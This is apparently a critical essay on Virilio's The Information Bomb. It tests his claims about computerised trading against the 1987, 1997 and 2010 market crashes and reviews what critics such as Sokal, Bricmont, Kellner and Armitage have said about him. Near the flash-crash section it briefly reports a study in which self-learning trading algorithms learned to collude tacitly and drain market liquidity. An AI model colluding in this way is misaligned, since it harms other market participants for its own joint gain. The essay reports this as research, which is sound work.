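Roll's figures show that a market could crash without program trading. They do not show that program trading protected anyone, because a sample of 23 markets is small and those that used computers differed from the others in many ways. Nor do they settle whether American program trading started a fall that people elsewhere then copied. Asian markets outside Japan were the first to drop sharply on 19 October, hours before New York opened, but this followed a bad week on Wall Street.

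Direct evidence of copying exists for Japan. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988), in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, surveyed institutional investors there and found that they were thinking mainly about the fall in American share prices. This kind of contagion needs fast news and nervous people, and it fits Virilio's general idea of interactivity better than it fits his example of program trading. It is less clear how new such contagion was. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* says the crash showed that technology connected markets to an unprecedented degree. Roll's second paper, *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989), found little evidence, outside the weeks around the crash, that links between markets had tightened over time.

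Hong Kong offers a rough test of whether giving investors time to think helps. Its stock exchange closed on Tuesday 20 October for the rest of the week. When it reopened the following Monday, many investors sold despite having had nearly a week to think, and share prices fell by about a third that day. Over the month, the Hong Kong market did worse than the American one.

### October 1997 and the Asian crisis

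American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, as the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms had recommended. They first used them on 27 October 1997, after share prices in Hong Kong had been falling steeply. Trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow was down 350 points. After trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in less than half an hour, and a second halt closed the market early. According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the day's loss of 7.18 per cent was the tenth largest since 1915. The Dow rose 4.7 per cent the next day.

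The triggers for a trading halt were fixed numbers of points, and shares had risen so much that 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent of the index. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers, starting at 10 per cent. Under the new rule, trading would not have halted on 27 October.

Virilio's complaint that circuit breakers did not prevent the Asian crash is odd, because they could stop trading in New York for an hour but did not apply to banks and currencies in Bangkok or Seoul, where the crisis was. He went further in his conversation with Armitage in 2000. Asked about the Kosovo war, he said that automated trading programmes had sparked off the Asian financial crisis. He and Armitage do not discuss any evidence for this.

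Economists instead point to Thailand's fixed exchange rate and dollar debts. Thailand had tied its currency, the baht, to the dollar. Its banks and companies took out short-term dollar loans and put much of the money into property and other long-term investments. When property prices fell and exports slowed, lenders and speculators doubted that the government could hold the exchange rate, and on 2 July 1997 it abandoned the peg. The baht fell, and companies that earned baht and owed dollars needed far more baht to repay their debts. The crisis reached Indonesia and Malaysia over the summer, and South Korea asked the International Monetary Fund for help in November.

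Economists disagree about how far the countries themselves caused the Asian financial crisis. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (1999), in *What Caused the Asian Currency and Financial Crisis?*, stress bad lending, implicit government guarantees and large trade deficits. Radelet and Sachs (1998), in *The East Asian Financial Crisis*, stress panic among foreign creditors. They calculate that private money flows to the five worst-hit countries swung from an inflow of $93 billion in 1996 to an outflow of $12 billion in 1997, a change equal to about 11 per cent of the countries' combined output. Most of the change came from banks refusing to renew loans, a decision made by credit departments rather than trading programs.

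The panic account does resemble a French economist's comment on the Asian crash that Virilio quotes in *The Information Bomb*, that rational behaviour by individuals "makes for an overall irrationality" (p. 113). Each bank that expects the others to leave has good reason to leave first, and together they cause the collapse they fear. This explanation is much better than the one Virilio gave Armitage. It also doesn't depend on real time, since the crisis took months to spread.

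### Could anything count against him?

Virilio says the 1997 crash would have been total in a truly global market (p. 107), so a crash that stays regional cannot count against his prediction. But five pages later he quotes a French trader who said that 500,000 screens around the world were following "a totally computerized stock market", so that everybody watched the Asian crash as it happened (p. 112). If the trader was right, the conditions for a total crash were already largely in place, but no total crash occurred.

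The claim is testable if it means that crashes become wider and deeper as links improve. The crashes of 1987 and 1997 don't fit that prediction, since markets had more computers and faster links in 1997, yet the 1987 crash was deeper and hit more countries at once. Two crashes are too few to prove a trend, however, and their circumstances differed.

Virilio did not use such a test. In a newspaper interview that Armitage (2008) posted to a mailing list, the interviewers report that Virilio saw the 2008 financial crisis as the most accomplished example of his theory. That crisis grew out of bad mortgages and banks' reliance on short-term loans. If a share crash, a currency crisis and a mortgage crisis all count as confirming a theory, whatever role computers played in each, the theory explains little about what computers do.

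### The flash crash and later research

A better example came on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell to about 9 per cent below its previous close and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. American regulators described the main events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when a fund company began to sell 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it would sell more as trading increased.

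High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly traded them among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Chicago exchange's computer then paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon rose, although some shares kept falling and briefly traded for a cent.

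This is the kind of feedback Virilio's theory describes, too fast for anyone to deliberate, but an automatic breaker helped to end it. The breaker's five-second pause was too short for people to think but long enough for new buying orders to arrive. The damage also stayed limited, and European exchanges had already closed for the night. The regulators begin their account with a person who chose a badly designed program that ignored price.

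Later studies suggest that the effect of fast traders depends on how many shares are moving sharply at once. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) found that these traders usually absorb selling when a single share moves sharply, but add to the pressure when several do. They are therefore least helpful in the general crashes that Virilio worried about. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found a different problem in simulations of self-learning trading algorithms, which learned to keep their joint profits high without communicating and made the market less liquid.

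Circuit breakers have had mixed results. American exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market kept working, although the S&P 500 still closed 12 per cent down on one of those days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show that a breaker can also cause the fall it is meant to prevent. As prices approach the trigger, investors who fear being locked in sell early, which makes a halt more likely. China introduced a breaker on 4 January 2016 that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the rule.

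## How critics and defenders have read the book

Virilio's first English reviewers argued mostly about his style and politics and paid little attention to his account of the 1987 crash. Two physicists had already attacked his use of science. Much of the English reception comes from John Armitage, who also interviewed Virilio about the Kosovo war. In *Paul Virilio Newsletter #3*, Armitage (2000) listed the only three reviews of the translation that he knew of, two of which he had written himself. He was also preparing a book of Virilio's interviews. Because he was a collaborator, his complaints are more telling than his praise.

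### Evidence and style

In New Left Review, Armitage says that the book proceeds by exaggeration and analogy, with an "often manic" tone and "capricious" evidence. He still recommends it to anyone who wants a critique of militarism that covers more than armies. Virilio calls this wider militarism "endo-colonization", in which a state or an industry turns methods of conquest on its own population and eventually on people's bodies. A reader who accepts this defence can learn from seeing spy satellites and advertising agencies discussed together, even when a particular newspaper story turns out to be weak evidence.

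The reviewer for Publishers Weekly complained in July 2000 that Virilio had little evidence for accusing the United States of waging an "information war", and thought many of his forecasts exaggerated. But the reviewer also called Virilio's scepticism a "refreshing antidote" to the Internet gurus who were promising a global village. That was a fair point when enthusiasm for the Internet was near its height. Still, a reader who hears two opposite exaggerations doesn't know which claims are true.

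Armitage (2000), in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, offers a bolder defence. He argues that Virilio's responses to technology are "ethical and emotional", so there may be little point in asking whether they are true. He also quotes Virilio's complaint that the French have no tolerance for irony, wordplay or arguments taken to excess. Virilio's remark that supermodels are "already mutants" who usher in the death of living language (p. 71) may well be best read as irony. But irony does not excuse a factual error such as Virilio's statement to Armitage that automated trading set off the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which began with the fall of the Thai baht. Armitage also claims, in the same article, that Virilio's work has almost always forecast later developments rather than followed them, and this praise depends on whether the forecasts were right.

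### Sokal and Bricmont on the physics

In 1996 the American physicist Alan Sokal tricked *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, into publishing a parody built around real quotations about science from French and American intellectuals, including Virilio. Sokal and the Belgian physicist Jean Bricmont then wrote a book about such quotations. It came out in France in 1997, a year before *La bombe informatique*, so its chapter on Virilio deals only with works from 1984 to 1995. The American edition, *Fashionable Nonsense*, followed in 1998.

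Some of the mistakes they found are elementary. Virilio wrote that physicists call acceleration and deceleration "positive and negative velocities". Velocity is speed in a given direction, and acceleration is how quickly velocity changes, so a train on a straight track at a steady 200 kilometres an hour has a high velocity but no acceleration. Sokal and Bricmont find the confusion surprising in a specialist on speed. Virilio also wrote that electrons travel at the speed of light, which relativity rules out for anything with mass. He called mass times velocity the "logistic equation", but physicists call it momentum. The real logistic equation, dx/dt = λx(1 − x), describes a population x that grows quickly at first and levels off as it approaches its limit.

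Sokal and Bricmont care less about Virilio's mistakes than about whether the physics is relevant. They say that a writer who applies a concept from physics to another subject should show why it applies there, and they found no such argument in the works they quote. They end the chapter by quoting a sentence of Virilio's that is 193 words long in French and, as far as they can see, means nothing. They also say that they sympathize with many of his political and social views and are not competent to judge the parts of his work unrelated to science.

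Their objection also applies to *The Information Bomb*. In one of the passages they attacked, Virilio contrasts the "passive" optics of lenses and telescopes with a new "active" optics of electronic waves. He repeats the contrast in the book, calling the new kind "active (wave) optics" (p. 66). Geometric optics treats light as rays that travel in straight lines, which is accurate enough for designing most lenses. Wave optics also explains how light spreads out after passing through a very narrow gap. Both describe the same light, and physicists worked out wave optics long before electronics. A webcam's lens bends light just as the lens of Galileo's telescope did. The passage still has a meaning, since Virilio goes on to say that events on a screen take precedence over the objects and places around the viewer, but this is a claim about attention that optics doesn't support.

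Virilio's claim that information is a third dimension of matter, after mass and energy (p. 140), is more interesting, because physics does connect information with energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and experimenters have since measured amounts close to that limit. But Landauer's result would not help Virilio, because the minimum heat released by erasing a bit has no bearing on whether wars of information must follow wars of energy.

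French writers gave two general defences when Sokal and Bricmont's book appeared, according to The Independent's *If the musings of French philosophers go over your head, don't worry*. The literary theorist Julia Kristeva, another of their targets, said that French writers use scientific theories as "poetic metaphors" rather than as provable assertions. The writer Pascal Bruckner, whom they had not criticized, said that French intellectuals are essayists more than philosophers, and that the essay is an impure form on the border of politics, literature and morality. Bruckner's description fits *The Information Bomb* and explains why Virilio jumps from topic to topic, but not why he needs physics to do so.

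Sokal and Bricmont answer defences like Kristeva's by arguing that a metaphor normally explains something unfamiliar through something familiar, so there is little point in explaining society to non-scientists through quantum mechanics. By that standard, Virilio's comparison with radioactivity is better than his use of the "indeterminacy principle" (p. 143), because most readers in 1998 knew something about radioactivity but few could have learned much from the principle. Virilio may not have intended metaphors at all. Armitage (2022), in *New Media, The Information Bomb, and The Overexposed City*, says that for Virilio the comparison of interactivity with radioactivity was "not a mere metaphor" but something very concrete. Armitage also accepts that the term "information bomb" comes from Einstein, although Virilio is the only known source for that attribution.

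In 2000 Armitage had answered Sokal and Bricmont differently, saying they were wrong to class Virilio as a postmodernist. Others have used the label too. The research library of the art project Former West, for example, describes Virilio's book as "mad, postmodern". Armitage has good reasons to reject the label. Virilio was a Christian and a humanist who took his philosophy from Edmund Husserl and Merleau-Ponty. He also called postmodernism a catastrophe in architecture and insisted that justice is "beyond deconstruction".

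This reply does not answer Sokal and Bricmont's chapter, which accuses Virilio of misusing physics, something a humanist can do as easily as anyone else. It would work if they had accused him of thinking that science is just one story among many, which is part of what they mean by postmodernism. In their introduction, they had already written that some of the writers they discuss reject the postmodernist label and that the criticisms do not depend on it. Armitage even offers Virilio's regular references to Einstein as evidence of his commitment to modern science, but if Virilio was that serious about relativity, his mistakes matter more.

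### Whether Virilio leaves room for resistance

Armitage's 2000 collection of essays on Virilio includes a long criticism by the American philosopher Douglas Kellner, *Virilio, War, and Technology*. Kellner judges the idea of an information bomb from Virilio's articles and interviews of 1995 to 1997 rather than from the book. He argues that Virilio formed his view of technology by studying war and then applied it to everything else. The approach worked for the Cold War, when military needs shaped the development of large central computers. It works less well for personal computers and the Internet, which people with little access to newspapers and television could use for their own political ends.

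Kellner sees technology as something people fight over. Governments and corporations try to control it, but citizens can put it to new uses, as the German critic Walter Benjamin hoped they would. Kellner finds almost nothing about this struggle in Virilio, and little about the companies that profit from new machines. He concludes that Virilio laments technology without offering a politics, but that the lament is useful for readers who have heard only praise of computers.

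The complaint about companies is less fair to *The Information Bomb*, which discusses advertisers and employers at some length (pp. 64–67). Kellner's own hopes for the Internet also look dated. He expected a softer and less violent capitalism to develop around it, although he warned about monopoly. He also overestimated how far civilian and military technology had separated. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from companies such as Google and Facebook.

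Armitage answers the charge of despair by saying that Virilio's politics are "not defeatist". He quotes Virilio as saying that resistance is always possible and starts with developing a "technological culture", by which Virilio presumably means a public that can judge machines as critically as it judges paintings. Virilio made one concrete proposal of this kind, which was that science museums should put a hall of accidents next to each hall of machines. He argued that every invention brings its own accident, as the ship brings the shipwreck. Air accident investigators do something similar when they publish the causes of crashes, and their reports have helped make flying much safer.

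The museum shows that Virilio had not given up, but it does not answer Kellner's main objection. People can know how machines fail without knowing who should control them or how to take control. Armitage's later work also weakens his reply. In a 2022 article, he contrasts Virilio with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who hoped that citizens could use digital technologies to rebuild democracy. Armitage argues that Virilio would dismiss this hope as an "urban illusion". If Armitage is right, Virilio believed that people could resist the new machines but not use them for democratic ends, which is very close to what Kellner said.

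### Surveillance and work

Virilio's reputation as a prophet rests largely on a few pages about surveillance and work (pp. 62–67). He says that the information revolution brings "generalized snooping" (p. 62). His main example is June Houston, an American who invited strangers to watch her home for signs of a ghost through online cameras. He mentions EarthCam, a website that already offered views from 172 cameras in 25 countries, and predicts that these "points of view" will become "points of sale" (p. 65). In France, 700,000 households could respond to a television advertisement with the remote control (p. 64). The country had just authorized electronic tags for prisoners on parole, and Virilio is sure that the authorities will extend them to other people who do not conform (pp. 66–67).

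Virilio then turns to employers, who liked mobile phones for removing the boundary between working hours and private life. Some British companies gave staff a phone along with a "zero-hour" contract, which does not guarantee any work. When the company needs you, he writes, "it calls and you come running" (p. 67). He compares this to domestic service and to the tagging of offenders.

All these practices existed when Virilio wrote, so most of the passage is observation rather than prediction. But he chose practices that were still small and said they mattered, and many of them grew. By the early 2020s, about a million people in Britain had zero-hours contracts, and delivery companies were summoning riders through an app. His actual predictions also held up well. Live video became a way of selling goods, and France extended electronic tagging to people awaiting trial and, from 2020, to violent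 partners.

In *Dromographic Stress Disorder*, a review for the British magazine *Mute*, Steve Beard (2000) found Virilio's remarks on online commerce the most interesting part of the book. He called Virilio an "electronic desert prophet" and made fun of his relish for doom, but agreed that webcams were turning people into one another's keepers. But he thought the marketer Seth Godin, then a vice president at Yahoo, was well ahead of Virilio. Godin advised companies to stop interrupting people with advertisements and instead ask their permission, offering a discount or a free sample in return for personal information. He pointed out that ten television advertisements cost ten times as much as one, whereas sending a subscriber another e-mail costs nothing.

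Godin described the later Internet better than Virilio did in one respect. Companies learned most of what they know about their users by offering free or cheap services, rarely with cameras. But Godin was too trusting about permission, since many users click "agree" without reading the terms.

Adi Kuntsman, who studies digital politics, makes a similar correction in *Socio-Political Figurations of Our Digital Everyday*, a 2019 tribute written after Virilio's death. Kuntsman calls the book prophetic but notes that Virilio thought about surveillance almost entirely in terms of seeing. Governments and companies now rely on data about everything from shopping to heartbeats to predict what people will do next. Kuntsman is right about Virilio's emphasis, although the French remote controls are an early example of collecting data without watching anybody.

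Kuntsman also asks whose life is getting faster. Employers expect ever more speed from their workers, but prisoners and refugees in detention centres spend their days waiting, and for them speed would be a privilege. This is a serious objection to dromology. Virilio himself says that speed is concentrated as wealth is accumulated (p. 11), so his theory should explain who goes without it, but in these pages he writes as if the whole world were accelerating together.

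### The forecast of a general crash

The philosopher Bert Olivier makes a larger claim for Virilio's foresight in a 2013 article for the South African site Thought Leader. He had already used *The Information Bomb* to explain WikiLeaks, which published secret American documents, and he saw Snowden's revelations about government surveillance of the public as further evidence that Virilio had anticipated "generalized snooping". Snowden's case fits well with Virilio's remark that whoever sees almost everything has nothing more to fear from immediate competitors (p. 62). WikiLeaks is a weaker example because it exposed a government to the public rather than the reverse. "Generalized snooping" is broad enough to cover both cases, so it is not much of a prediction.

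Olivier then argues that cyber attacks vindicate Virilio's warning of "an economic and social crash" (p. 67). His examples include the attack that blocked Estonian government, business and media websites in 2007, and GhostNet, a spying network that reached confidential information in more than 100 countries. But Estonia recovered, and GhostNet's operators were stealing information, not trying to break anything. Olivier's case therefore depends on what a future attack could do, which can't show that Virilio's forecast was right. Virilio also thought that hackers' viruses mattered far less than an accident arising from the connections themselves (p. 134), so even a devastating attack would support a different theory from his.

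Kuntsman's praise raises another difficulty because Kuntsman, like Tamás, equates the information bomb with information overload. A forecast of overload is much easier to fulfil than a forecast of a worldwide accident. Virilio put his warning of a crash on the same page as his remarks on zero-hours contracts. Employers were already using those contracts, but his only support for the crash was an analogy between the "virtual bubble" of the financial markets and the "visual bubble" of a politics of watching everyone.
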